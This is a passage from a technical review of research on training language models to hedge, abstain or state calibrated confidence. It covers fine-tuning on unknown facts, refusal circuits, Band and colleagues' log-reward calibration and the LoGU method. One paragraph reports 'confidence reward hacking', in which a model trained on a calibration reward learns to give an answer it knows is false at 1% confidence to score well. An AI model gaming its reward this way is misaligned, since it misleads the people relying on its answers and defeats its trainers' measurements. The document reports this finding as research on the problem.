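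They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and questions made from Wikidata. To sort the questions by familiarity, they asked the model each one with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they recorded the model's most likely answer and sixteen random samples, for a total of 170 answers per question.

| Category | Rule | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most likely answer always right | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
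| Maybe known | Most likely answer sometimes right | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| Weakly known | Most likely answer never right, but some samples are | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | All 170 answers wrong | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

This is a much stricter test of ignorance than five wrong answers in a row. It also held up well. After fine-tuning, no version of the model got more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions right.

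The researchers then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on new questions usually peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Up to that point, the unknown examples did almost no harm. After fifty passes, the model had learned all the unknown examples and its accuracy had dropped. For a model trained only on unknown facts, accuracy fell from 37.5% at the peak to 25.8% after fifty passes, and from 95.6% to 55.8% on the highly known questions.

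A simple linear formula describes most of the variation:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u,

where k is the share of the training set made up of known examples the model has learned, and u is the same for unknown ones. On seven kinds of question that were absent from training, the coefficients were 3.2 and −3.0. Learning where unfamiliar places are thus made the model worse at naming the founders of companies, though with a little over a third of the effect it had on the kinds of question in the training data.

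Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model had probably learned a general habit of giving answers it had no basis for. Some of the errors could also come from the model giving newly learned names in the wrong context. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes work by Sun and colleagues (2025) in which newly learned answers became more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

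Replacing the answers to unknown examples with "I don't know" prevented most of the damage. The next table shows the results when half the training examples were unknown. I converted the published percentages into counts per 100 test questions.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers, stopped early | 43 | 57 | 0 |
| True answers, fifty passes | 39 | 61 | 0 |
| "I don't know" for unknown facts, stopped early | 36 | 22 | 41 |
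| "I don't know" for unknown facts, fifty passes | 34 | 21 | 44 |

With early stopping, training on the relabelled data led to about seven fewer right answers and about 35 fewer wrong ones. That is an improvement unless a right answer does at least five times as much good as an error does harm. But the experiment used one model and single-fact questions, and most fine-tuning data consists of longer answers.

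### Cutting or flagging unfamiliar claims

Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) studied longer answers in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*. They used two existing collections of human-written replies, LIMA for general requests and LFRQA for seven fields including biomedicine and finance. Their method, UNIT, first finds the claims in each reply that the model likely doesn't know.

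The method estimates a claim's uncertainty from the other words the model might have written. For example, in the sentence "She was born in 1908", the model might give 1908 a probability of 0.05 after "born in", all other years 0.45 together, and words such as "Norway" the remaining 0.5. The method ignores words like "Norway" because they would begin a different kind of claim, so the support for 1908 is 0.05 out of 0.50, or 0.1. It multiplies these ratios over all the words of the claim and subtracts the product from 1, which here gives an uncertainty of at least 0.9. The most uncertain quarter of claims in a dataset count as unfamiliar. This cutoff is arbitrary, since it marks a quarter of the claims however much the model knows.

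One version of UNIT cuts these claims and has a language model join up the rest. The other keeps the whole reply and adds a "reflection" at the end, which lists the claims the model is unsure of, or gives a general warning if there are more than ten.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B on various mixtures of the two collections, then tested both models on 500 biographies and 500 WildHallucinations subjects that have no Wikipedia page. Cutting raised factual precision in all 32 comparisons. With all of LFRQA as training data, it raised Llama's precision from 50% to 71% on biographies and from 74% to 89% on the other subjects. It raised Qwen's much less, from 50% to 54% and from 81% to 83%.

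These models made only three passes through the data, and Gekhman and colleagues found unknown facts harmless after more passes than that. A likely reason is that a model learns from long replies how much detail to give, and can learn this well before it has memorised any new fact. Some of the gain may also come from shorter answers, which tend to be more precise.

The drawback was less informative answers. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a reference model and judged which was more informative, with instructions to ignore accuracy. Llama's score fell in all 16 comparisons and Qwen's in five of 16. Because invented details counted as information, some of this drop did not make the answers less useful to readers.

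The reflections left the precision of the answers roughly unchanged, as intended, but they did poorly at identifying errors. Wu and colleagues averaged the share of wrong claims that each model flagged and the share of correct claims that it did not flag. Flagging at random would score 50%, and the models scored between 48.7% and 55.4%. A model that flagged 30% of its wrong claims and 20% of its correct ones would score 55%.

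Part of the problem was that the models' uncertainty was a weak guide to which claims were false. When the researchers checked the flags against the model's measured uncertainty instead of the truth, the scores rose to between 57% and 72%, so the models had learned something about their own uncertainty. But flagging claims directly by measured uncertainty, even with the best possible cutoff, would rarely have scored above 65% against the truth. All the tests used material unlike the training data, so they don't show whether the flags would have been more accurate on material closer to it.

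### Signals inside the network

A model that refuses at the wrong times may still have an internal signal of what it doesn't know. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found patterns of activity that indicate whether a model recognises a name, such as that of an athlete or a film. They found these patterns in a model trained only to predict text, but changing the same patterns in the chat version altered how often it refused. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have made refusal depend on a signal the model already had.

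Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found a related mechanism, in which a model refuses by default and recognising a name switches the refusal off. This would explain errors about people a model barely knows. Brandvik's name could be familiar enough to switch off the refusal even though the model never learned her birth year.

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looked for the parts of a network that decide between answering and declining. The study tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights on three kinds of question: questions nobody can answer, questions about a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and multi-step questions that lacked a needed document. Just before the first word of each reply, it compared the model's score for the most likely word to begin an answer with its score for the most likely word to begin a refusal, such as "Unfortunately".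 In 97.6% of cases, the higher score matched what the model then did.

The gap between the two scores correctly ranked pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable question 81% of the time on average. The models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

To find the components responsible, the researchers attached an adjustable dial to each of the most promising candidates. They tuned the dials to favour answers on answerable questions and refusals on the rest, while adding pressure first to open all the dials and then to close them. The components whose dials resisted the pressure made up the circuit, typically about 5% of the network. Nguyen and colleagues describe a push towards answering that builds up in the earlier layers, and a later push towards refusing that is often too weak to reverse it.

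The evidence for two opposing groups of components, one for refusing and one for answering, is mixed. Strengthening the "refusal" components cut wrongful answers from 29.6% to 19.7%, but removing them produced more new refusals than new answers in four of the ten models. Removing the "answer" components should have made models refuse more, but it mostly made them answer more.

A small classifier that used the circuit's activity still chose correctly between answering and declining 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the models' own preference. On two sets of questions it had not been trained on, it beat that preference for every model, by 6.9 percentage points on average. This suggests that different kinds of question share some of the information about when to refuse. However, the researchers looked for one circuit per model across all three sets together, so they did not test whether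 each kind of question would have led to the same circuit. They also left out wrong answers to answerable questions, such as a wrong birth year.

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, compared two types of question separately. One set was ambiguous, such as asking when the film *Casino Royale* came out without saying which version. The other asked about things that don't exist, such as the author of an invented novel. They made each question by changing a detail in one that had a clear answer. From 64 such pairs for each set, they computed one "direction" for ambiguity and another for missing knowledge, subtracting averages in the same way Kumaran and colleagues did on Gemma.

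Adding either direction to the activity in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B made the model decline more of the questions it should decline, and subtracting it made the model decline fewer. Subtracting the ambiguity direction also reduced refusals on questions about the invented subjects. The cosine similarity between the two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was only 0.163, but this was well above the roughly 0.02 by which random directions differed from zero.

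Adding a direction also made the model decline more questions that it could answer, so the direction acts more like a push towards declining than a detector of ignorance. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a compatible result from a wider comparison. It found that refusals for ignorance share a direction even with refusals of harmful requests, and that the features specific to each reason appear mainly in later layers.

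Refusals for different kinds of missing information therefore seem to have a partly shared basis. The evidence for this is stronger for the act of declining than for the judgement that information is missing. Itai and colleagues studied only two small models and tested them on questions built like the ones used to find the directions. An invented novel is also an easier case than a real person about whom the model knows two of four facts.

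### What should carry over to a new subject

If the fallback account is right, training a model to hedge teaches it what to write when it doesn't know something, and when to write it. The wording it learns should transfer widely, because the fallback by definition doesn't depend on the question. Consistent with this, harm in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment also spread to unseen kinds of question, although the effect was smaller there.

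A model trained to hedge on biographies could learn to rely on a general signal of ignorance, which would also work for questions about a disease or a novel. It could equally learn to hedge on unusual surnames or in any sentence that contains a date. These cues largely agree on biographies, so the training gives the model little reason to prefer the general one. The classifier that Nguyen and colleagues built did carry over to new questions, but it had been trained on three very different kinds of question.

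A model trained only on biographies may therefore hedge more on every subject without hedging the claims that need it. Experiments can detect this by testing the model on plots and medicine and comparing how often it hedges wrong claims and correct ones. If both rates rise by the same amount, the model has carried over the hedging phrases but not the ability to tell which claims are likely to be wrong.

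## Training on trivia and testing on biographies

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) tested transfer in the opposite direction, from other subjects to biographies. They trained Llama 2 7B, the same early model that Kang and colleagues used, to state its confidence in paragraphs about quiz questions, and then had it write about people. Their paper was the first full demonstration that training can put roughly calibrated hedges into long answers.

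### Calibration as a reader's forecast

Calibration is easy to check when a reply contains one claim and one stated confidence level. It is harder to check when a paragraph contains many claims, with different degrees of doubt expressed in different words. Band and colleagues therefore score a reader's forecasts instead of the text. The reader sees the paragraph, later gets a question on the same topic, and divides 100% probability among the possible answers. The model counts as calibrated for that reader if the reader's forecasts are calibrated.

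Suppose a paragraph about Ilse Brandvik gives a 60% chance that she taught at the University of Oslo and a 40% chance that she taught at Bergen. A reader who trusts these numbers will forecast 60% for Oslo. Checking whether such forecasts are calibrated takes more than one paragraph, but a thousand would be enough.

The definition depends on the reader, so the same text can be calibrated for one person and not for another. If one person reads "I am fairly sure" as 95% and another reads it as 70%, at most one of them will get calibrated forecasts from it. The strictest version of the definition covers the probabilities the reader gives to all possible answers, but the experiments used a weaker version that checks only the answer the reader thinks most likely.

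### Turning eight attempts into one paragraph

The first training step gave Llama examples of hedged paragraphs. Band and colleagues took 10,000 questions from TriviaQA and had a language model turn each into an open-ended request, such as a request for a paragraph about the classic novel whose young hero hides in an apple barrel at sea. Llama wrote eight paragraphs for each request. Anthropic's Claude 2 then summarised the eight in one paragraph, stating each claim with a confidence based on how often it appeared. If six of the paragraphs placed Brandvik at Oslo and two at Bergen, the summary might give Oslo 75% and Bergen 25%.

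The researchers then fine-tuned Llama to produce the summary directly from the request, a step they call summary distillation. The training examples therefore contain hedges where this particular model is unsure. Kang and colleagues found the same match necessary for refusals.

The confidence in a summary reflects only how consistently Llama repeats a claim. Summary distillation therefore teaches faithfulness, and it improves calibration only to the extent that Llama repeats true claims more consistently than false ones.

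### Rewarding the probability of the true answer

The second step is reinforcement learning, and it uses the true answers. The model writes a paragraph, a reader forecasts the answer to the original question, and the model's reward is

reward = ln(probability the reader gave to the true answer).

The table shows the reward for three forecasts about Brandvik's university, assuming Oslo and Bergen are the only candidates. The last column is the average reward if the model's evidence makes Oslo 60% likely.

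| Reader's probability for Oslo | Reward if Oslo is right | Reward if Bergen is right | Average at a 60% chance of Oslo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.98 |
| 0.6 | −0.51 | −0.92 | −0.67 |
| 0.05 | −3.00 | −0.05 | −1.82 |

The reward is highest, at 0, when the reader is certain of the right answer. If Oslo is right, moving the reader's forecast from 0.6 to 0.9 raises the reward by only 0.41, while moving it from 0.6 to 0.05 lowers the reward by 2.48. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, Band and colleagues set a minimum probability of 0.0001, which keeps the reward from falling below about −9.2.

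The honest forecast has the best average in the table, and no other forecast could beat it. If the reader's probability for Oslo is r, the average reward is 0.6 ln r + 0.4 ln(1 − r). Its slope, 0.6/r − 0.4/(1 − r), is zero only at r = 0.6. For any true chance p, a forecast of r instead of p costs, on average,

p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)),

which is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise.

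Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule strictly proper if only the honest forecast gives the highest expected score. The log score, which they trace back to at least 1952, and the Brier score are both strictly proper. Rewarding a model with the probability it gives to the true answer looks just as sensible but is not strictly proper. The average reward for Brandvik would be 0.6r + 0.4(1 − r), or 0.4 + 0.2r, which is highest at r = 1. A model trained on that rule would learn to sound certain whenever it thought one answer more likely than the other.

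The reward also depends on which probability the log applies to. In another common design, the model gives one answer with a confidence c, and the reward is ln c if the answer is right and ln(1 − c) if it is wrong. An honest answer at 60% confidence still scores −0.67 on average, but a model can score −0.01 by giving an answer it knows to be false and stating 1% confidence in it. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and show that it can arise when models train on ordinary question sets. It fails under Band and colleagues' rule, because a paragraph about a deliberately wrong answer leads the reader to assign almost no probability to the true one. Their rule therefore rewards both knowing the answer and being honest about doubt.

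The mathematics doesn't guarantee that training will produce calibrated paragraphs. A quiz question has one right answer, so a model earns the highest reward by knowing every answer and stating it with certainty. A model with gaps in its knowledge does best by reporting its actual confidence as percentages, but only an experiment can show whether training teaches it to do so.

Having Claude read every paragraph during this step would have been slow and expensive, so the researchers instead used two smaller models trained on Claude's readings. One listed the possible answers in a paragraph, and the other gave each answer a probability. These probabilities didn't have to add up to one, so the model being trained could have written paragraphs that led the smaller models to rate every answer as likely. To discourage this, the researchers subtracted a penalty that grew with the gap between the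 total and one.

### Results on trivia, science and medicine

For comparison, Band and colleagues trained the same Llama model on the same quiz questions with reinforcement learning that rewarded paragraphs only for containing the right answer. These paragraphs included no statements of confidence.

The main measure was expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by stated confidence. Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 90% confidence and gets 80% of them right, then gives another 50 at 60% confidence and gets 40% of them right. The gaps are 10 and 20 percentage points, so the error is 15 points.

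Claude acted as the reader in the quiz tests and was instructed to ignore anything it already knew about the answer. Each table cell gives accuracy followed by calibration error in percentage points. Jeopardy is another set of quiz questions, SciQ contains science exam questions, and BioASQ contains biomedical questions written by experts.

| Test | Trained for accuracy only | Summary distillation | Summary distillation, then log reward |
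|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.3%, 36.7 | 61.0%, 16.6 | 64.7%, 10.8 |
| Jeopardy | 64.1%, 35.9 | 62.5%, 16.2 | 65.7%, 8.8 |
| SciQ | 56.1%, 43.9 | 54.9%, 31.3 | 56.9%, 21.3 |
| BioASQ | 38.0%, 62.0 | 38.5%, 38.9 | 38.9%, 34.2 |
| Biographies, per claim | 39.9%, 60.1 | 44.5%, 30.1 | 46.8%, 26.6 |

The fully trained model was better calibrated than the comparison model and at least as accurate on every test. But the large drop in calibration error is less impressive than it looks. Band and colleagues treated every unhedged answer as 100% confident, which makes the comparison model's calibration error equal to its error rate, and almost any hedging would have improved on that.

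Two other baselines are harder to beat. Llama with eight example summaries in its prompt, without further training, had a calibration error of 25.7 points on TriviaQA and 32.4 on SciQ. Summaries that Claude made from eight Llama attempts at each test question had errors of 11.2 and 29.5. The fully trained model matched Claude's summaries on trivia and clearly beat them on science, while writing only one paragraph per question. Training with the log reward evidently taught it more than how often it repeats the same answer.

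A model can have a low calibration error even when the reader can't use its hedges to judge which answers to doubt. For example, a model that is right 65% of the time would have no calibration error if it attached "65% sure" to every answer. Band and colleagues therefore plotted accuracy against stated confidence. On TriviaQA, the trained model used a wide range of confidence levels, and its accuracy was close to its stated confidence across that range.

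On less familiar subjects the model was probably too sure of itself. If all its miscalibration was overconfidence, its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. That comes to about 76% on TriviaQA, 78% on SciQ and 73% on BioASQ. Accuracy, meanwhile, fell from 65% on TriviaQA to 39% on BioASQ. On this reading, the model hardly lowered its confidence when it moved to a subject it knew much less about. (Part of the gap may come from paragraphs that gave no answer to the question, which the researchers counted as wrong with 100% confidence.)

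Some of the sample paragraphs show how hedging can help. One question asked what Hiram Percy Maxim invented for guns (a silencer). The model trained for accuracy named only the Maxim machine gun. The fully trained model gave the Maxim gun 50%, the silencer 25% and the machine gun 25%. A reader relying on the unhedged paragraph would assign the correct answer zero probability, for the minimum reward of −9.2, while the hedged paragraph's 25% gives a reward of ln 0.25, or −1.39.

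Hedging lowers the reward when the plain answer is right. Both models named the HEXA gene as the one most often mutated in Tay-Sachs disease, but the fully trained model gave it a probability of only 70% and gave 30% to another gene. Its reward was −0.36, compared with 0 for the answer without hedging. In a third example, on a question about cell growth, the fully trained model gave 70% to a wrong answer and 10% to the right one.

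### The human readers

Band and colleagues repeated the TriviaQA test with people in place of Claude, using 1,008 questions and a paragraph from each of three models. The results were close to the automated ones.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error, human readers | Calibration error, Claude as reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for accuracy only | 59.6% | 40.4 | 36.7 |
| Summary distillation | 57.4% | 16.3 | 16.6 |
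| Summary distillation, then log reward | 60.1% | 11.6 | 10.8 |

This matters because the training used only artificial readers. The model could have learned phrasing that worked on them but meant something else to people, though apparently it did not.

The readers were far from typical, though. Of 117 crowdworkers who took a short test, 32 gave the expected reading. The researchers gave those 32 a test of about an hour, kept the best 15, and later dropped five whose readings stopped agreeing with Claude's. They told the workers to interpret the paragraphs literally and showed them the correct answer. The workers recorded how much confidence each paragraph expressed in its leading answer and whether that answer was right.

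Even after this selection, individual readings differed. For the fully trained model, the correlation between the workers' confidence figures and Claude's was 0.63, compared with 0.99 for the unhedged paragraphs. The similar calibration errors therefore show agreement on average more than agreement about each paragraph. The test shows that careful people can extract usable probabilities from the text when told to, but not what people do with hedges when they haven't been told how to read them.

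### What carried over to biographies

For the biography test, the models wrote a paragraph about each of 500 people from the FActScore collection. Claude graded the paragraphs claim by claim, following the FActScore method but leaving out subjective claims. It also assigned each claim a confidence. It took percentages as stated and interpreted verbal hedges using a short list based on a study of human readers, in which "likely" meant 75% and "possible" meant 30%.

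None of the models had trained on biographies, yet the fully trained one hedged throughout its paragraphs. When asked about Rory Byrne, a South African designer of Formula One cars, it gave 75% confidence that he had been a chief designer for teams like Ferrari and McLaren, and 50% that he had designed cars for teams like Williams, Benetton and Lotus. The model trained for accuracy said without hedging that he joined Williams in 1981, which is wrong.

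The hedges in this paragraph are useful but rough. One percentage covers several teams, so a reader can't tell which of them to doubt. Byrne designed cars for Ferrari and Benetton, but not for McLaren, Williams or Lotus. The model also stated 90% confidence that he had won several design awards, including the Loeb Award, a prize for business journalism.

Accuracy on biographies rose from 39.9% for the comparison model to 46.8%. This figure counts both hedged and unhedged claims, so it is not the same as factual precision. Band and colleagues were surprised that summary distillation alone beat training for accuracy. They attribute this to a larger share of less precise claims, which are easier to get right, so some of the gain came from being less specific.

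The trained model's calibration error on biographies was 26.6 points, less than half the comparison model's, but the comparison model was again counted as 100% confident in everything. A blanket hedge is a stricter standard. If the trained model had attached "65% sure", roughly its accuracy on trivia, to every claim in its biographies, its calibration error would have been about 18 points. The 26.6-point figure therefore can't show that the model hedged the right claims. The plot of accuracy against confidence is better evidence. Band and colleagues describe it as showing "non-trivial calibration" on biographies, a more modest description than they give of the trivia results.

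GPT-4, a stronger model, had a lower calibration error on this test than the trained model when it was simply told to indicate its uncertainty with probabilities. Its error was 21.0 points and its accuracy was 76.0%. Without the instruction, its error was 28.2 points, slightly worse than that of the much smaller trained model.

The log reward also helped less on biographies, where it reduced the calibration error left by summary distillation by 12%, compared with 35% on TriviaQA. This may be because the reward depended on the answer to only one question per paragraph during training, so the surrounding details, such as a birth year in a paragraph about an invention, did not directly affect it. The biography test scores every detail, so the rise in calibration error from 10.8 points on TriviaQA to 26.6 on biographies reflects a change in what the researchers scored as well as a change of subject.

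These results are evidence of transfer from trivia to biographies, but transfer in the other direction may be harder. Quiz questions cover books, birds, planets and people, so a model trained on them would gain little from a crude habit that works on biographies, such as hedging every date. Many quiz questions are also about people, so biographies are partly familiar to a model trained on trivia. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how a model trained only on biographies would hedge when describing the plot of a novel or the symptoms of a disease.

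### A graded hedge against a refusal

Band and colleagues argue that a refusal is better than a confident error but worse than a graded hedge, because a refusal gives the reader no candidate answers and no idea how likely each is. In their example, a doctor has to choose a treatment, and a clinical model is unsure of the diagnosis. The model can refuse, or it can put Condition A at 60% and mention B and C as possibilities, so that the doctor knows which conditions to test for.

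To make the argument precise, suppose a right answer gives the reader a loss of 0, a wrong answer a loss of 1, and "I don't know" a loss of β, between 0 and 1. Acting on a calibrated 60% diagnosis gives an average loss of 0.4, so a reader whose β is 0.5 should act on it and a reader whose β is 0.1 should not. Each reader should act when the model's confidence is above 1 − β. This is the confidence threshold from Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule, but each reader applies their own, so the model doesn't need information about the stakes. If the model had refused and the reader had no other information, the first reader's loss would have been 0.5 instead of 0.4. The second reader's would have been 0.1 either way.

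Band and colleagues adapt a theorem from decision theory that extends this to any β. If the forecasts are calibrated, readers who act on them at their own threshold do at least as well on average as they would at any other threshold, including one that makes them decline whenever there is any doubt. A hedge would therefore never be worse than a refusal, since a reader can always ignore the guess.

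This is an argument, not an experimental finding. The experiments measured calibration error as a stand-in for good decisions and recorded no decisions. None of the comparison models had been trained to refuse. A refusal would also have been heavily penalized in the quiz tests, because a paragraph with no answer counted as a fully confident error.

The conclusion also depends on the forecasts being calibrated, and they were not calibrated on unfamiliar subjects. For example, the model might state an answer with 73% confidence when such answers are right 39% of the time, roughly the averages estimated above for biomedical questions. A reader with a β of 0.5 would act on the answer and incur an average loss of 0.61, compared with 0.5 for a refusal.

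Readers also have to understand the numbers. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) agree that refusing can withhold valuable information, but they object that hedges are unclear. Even "an 80% chance" could describe how sure the model is or how often such answers are right, and the two differ in a badly calibrated model. They add that software that uses a model's answers has no obvious way to treat a hedged claim. Later training methods partly address this. In *LoVeC*, for example, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) train the model to put a numerical score after each sentence. Band and colleagues acknowledge that many of their model's hedges were percentages, which are easier to interpret than ordinary phrases, and suggest tailoring verbal hedges to their readers.

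Finally, readers who understand the numbers also have to act on them. Kalai and colleagues' worry about people who disregard warnings applies most to cautious readers, for whom a wrong answer is much worse than no answer. With a β of 0.1, a doctor who remembers Condition A but forgets the 60% incurs an average penalty of 0.4, four times the penalty for a refusal.

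## Rewriting wrong claims as "I am not sure"

Band and colleagues' model gives odds for its guesses. A simpler approach is to train a model to state which details it doesn't know, without guessing. Yang and colleagues built a method for this called LoGU, which they released in October 2024 and presented at the ACL conference in July 2025. A model trained this way would write "I am not sure when she was born" instead of giving the year as 1911, which works like a refusal for a single detail.

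The method targets two faults. Models rarely hedge, and when they do, they often hedge correct answers. Five newer models that Sadi and colleagues tested in 2026 still had both faults, leaving most of their wrong answers unhedged and hedging 11.1% of their right ones.

### Turning errors into hedges

The training data starts from the model's own answers. Suppose the model writes that Ilse Brandvik was a Norwegian botanist, born in 1911, who taught at Bergen. GPT-4o splits this into claims and checks each one against Wikipedia or web pages, as in FActScore. If the year and university are wrong, GPT-4o rewrites those claims as hedges, using patterns such as "I am not sure when", and joins them to the correct claims, which it leaves unchanged.

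Not every wrong claim becomes a hedge, because too many would make the text tiresome to read. Yang and colleagues set a target share α for the hedges and convert

the smaller of α/(1 − α) × (number of correct claims) and (number of wrong claims).

They chose α = 0.2, which allows one hedge for every four correct claims, and they delete any wrong claims left over.

On biographies, most of the wrong claims are left over. Mistral-7B, one of the two models in the study, averages 17.7 correct and 27.9 wrong claims per biography. A quarter of 17.7 is about 4.4, so a typical rewritten biography would contain four hedges and omit more than twenty errors. On LongFact, a set of questions across many subjects, the same model averages 28.4 correct claims and 4.6 wrong ones, so nearly every error can become a hedge. The biographies therefore train a model to omit uncertain claims much more than to hedge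 them.

The hedges also mark what the checker rejected, whether or not the model was uncertain about it. Band and colleagues' training summaries instead expressed doubt wherever the model's repeated attempts disagreed. Even if Mistral wrote "Bergen" every time, LoGU would still turn it into a hedge. It would also hedge a true claim that the checker couldn't confirm.

Hedging claims one at a time leaves contradictions in some of the rewritten text, where two claims overlap. One training example, about Queen Suthida of Thailand, states that she received the title of Queen Consort and later adds that the writer doesn't know her specific royal title. Another credits Leibniz with developing calculus and then expresses uncertainty about whether he invented "the Leibniz calculus".

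### Imitation, then preference

In the imitation round, the model learns to hedge by reproducing the rewritten answers, about 39,000 of them for Mistral. The preference round, which uses DPO, is supposed to teach it which claims to hedge.

For that round, the researchers also make a deliberately bad version of each answer, which hedges correct claims and leaves wrong ones unchanged. Training favours the well-hedged version over the original, and both over the badly hedged one.

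Both rounds adjust only some of the weights in the network's attention layers, which relate the words of a text to one another. Earlier research had located factual knowledge mostly in other layers. The aim was to change when the model expresses uncertainty without altering the facts stored in it.

The questions came from three collections. Bios covers 500 people from Wikipedia, and WildHallu is Zhao and colleagues' collection of names from real conversations. LongFact has 1,140 questions on 38 topics, mainly in the social sciences, humanities and STEM, according to *HalluLens* (2025), a hallucination benchmark. LoGU's most striking results are on biographies, but these supplied only 21% of Mistral's examples in the imitation round, while LongFact supplied 75% and WildHallu 4%.

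### Precision and hedge accuracy

Yang and colleagues measured factual precision and what can be called hedge accuracy, the share of hedges that concern something the model doesn't know. To judge a hedge such as "I am not sure when she was born", they asked the original model when Brandvik was born and counted the hedge as accurate if the answer was wrong. They used GPT-4o to screen out hedges too vague to turn into a question.

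| Model and test set | Precision, untrained | After imitation | After both rounds | Hedge accuracy after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Bios | 38.8% | 54.5% | 65.4% | 80.7% |
| Mistral-7B, WildHallu | 71.5% | 79.2% | 84.4% | 61.8% |
| Mistral-7B, LongFact | 86.2% | 88.6% | 91.3% | 54.6% |
| Llama3-8B, Bios | 51.9% | 58.5% | 71.4% | 70.9% |
| Llama3-8B, WildHallu | 74.4% | 78.9% | 86.0% | 52.8% |
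| Llama3-8B, LongFact | 85.5% | 87.5% | 91.5% | 47.5% |

Precision rose in every case, and it rose most where the untrained model was worst. But Mistral's biographies still contain, on average, about 6.5 wrong claims stated without a hedge, and 6.3 hedges. About a third of the unhedged claims in these biographies are false, and readers may trust them more because other claims are hedged.

Much of the gain in precision comes from the preference round. Without the imitation round, Mistral reached 68.7% precision on biographies, slightly better than with both rounds, but its hedge accuracy fell from 80.7% to 76.6%. Llama's precision also rose, to 74.8%, while its hedge accuracy fell to 62.4%.

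Training is useful only if it works better than a prompt. When the prompt told Mistral to express uncertainty about anything unfamiliar, its precision on biographies rose only to 43.6%. The hedges it did write were 76.6% accurate, nearly as accurate as the trained model's. On LongFact, the prompted model made fewer errors than the trained one (1.9 per answer against 2.1), but its precision of 88.5% implies only about 14 correct claims per answer, half as many as it wrote without the prompt. The trained model kept about 22.

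A sampling method based on semantic entropy, which is how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when it answers repeatedly, also worked well for selecting claims to hedge. The researchers used it to hedge the least certain tenth of Mistral's claims. On biographies, 83.1% of these hedges were accurate, a higher share than with LoGU. Precision barely moved, to 41.7%, because most of the claims were wrong and only a tenth were hedged.

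The trained models' hedges are more specific than the prompted models', which makes them more useful to a reader. Prompted models often wrote that they had no detailed information about a person's early life. After training, dates made up 26% of Mistral's hedges on biographies and 39% of Llama's. However, a model would also hedge this way if it had merely learned that dates in biographies tend to be wrong.

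The trained model can still place the hedge clumsily. In an answer that Yang and colleagues present as a success, it writes that Aegon the Conqueror, a king in George R. R. Martin's novels, was born in 27 BC, "though I am not sure when exactly this event occurred".

### The price of hedging

Precision doesn't show how many correct claims a model loses to achieve it. Yang and colleagues published the average number of correct and wrong claims in Mistral's answers, so subtraction gives the number lost. For Llama they give only precision and errors, but those two figures imply the number of correct claims, and the same calculation reproduces Mistral's published counts.

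| Model and test set | Errors removed per answer | Correct claims lost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Bios | 21.4 | 5.4 |
| Mistral-7B, WildHallu | 4.8 | 1.9 |
| Mistral-7B, LongFact | 2.5 | 6.6 |
| Llama3-8B, Bios | 15.6 | 9.9 |
| Llama3-8B, WildHallu | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| Llama3-8B, LongFact | 5.1 | 18.5 |

On biographies, Mistral avoids four errors for every correct claim it loses, which almost any reader would accept. On LongFact, it loses 2.7 correct claims for every error it avoids. That is worthwhile only if an error does at least 2.7 times as much harm as a correct claim does good (about 3.6 times for Llama). A reader asking about a drug dose might accept that, but someone who wants an overview of a historical period probably wouldn't.

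Yang and colleagues say their method preserves the comprehensiveness of the answers. The LongFact answers stayed about the same length, but Mistral's contained 23% fewer correct claims and Llama's about 42% fewer. Some of the lost claims may have been padding, and the study couldn't measure completeness because none of the three collections lists the facts an answer should contain. But with losses this large, similar length is not enough to show that the answers remained comprehensive.

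The counts also show that hedging accounts for little of the improvement on biographies. Mistral made 21.4 fewer errors per biography and added 6.3 hedges. Even if every hedge replaced an error, about 15 errors disappeared without a hedge, and the average biography shrank from 401 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 256. Mistral learned to leave out claims this way from the rewritten examples.

On LongFact the model had the opposite problem. It added 5.4 hedges but removed only 2.5 errors, so more than half of the hedges either replaced correct claims or were about details the original answer hadn't mentioned.

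### Compared with hedging blindly

Comparing the hedge accuracy of 80.7% on biographies with 54.6% on LongFact is misleading, because a hedge placed at random is far more likely to fall on a wrong claim in the biographies.

If a program hedged claims chosen at random from Mistral's original answers, 61% of its hedges would be accurate on biographies, where 27.9 of every 45.6 claims are wrong. On LongFact, where 4.55 of every 33 claims are wrong, only 14% would be. The last column shows how much of the gap between this random hedging and perfect hedging the trained model closes.

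| Mistral-7B | Blind hedging | Trained model | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bios | 61% | 80.7% | 50% |
| WildHallu | 29% | 61.8% | 47% |
| LongFact | 14% | 54.6% | 47% |

On this measure, the large gap between the subjects disappears. Llama covers less of the distance (44% on Bios, 37% on WildHallu and 39% on LongFact), but it is also about equally selective across subjects.

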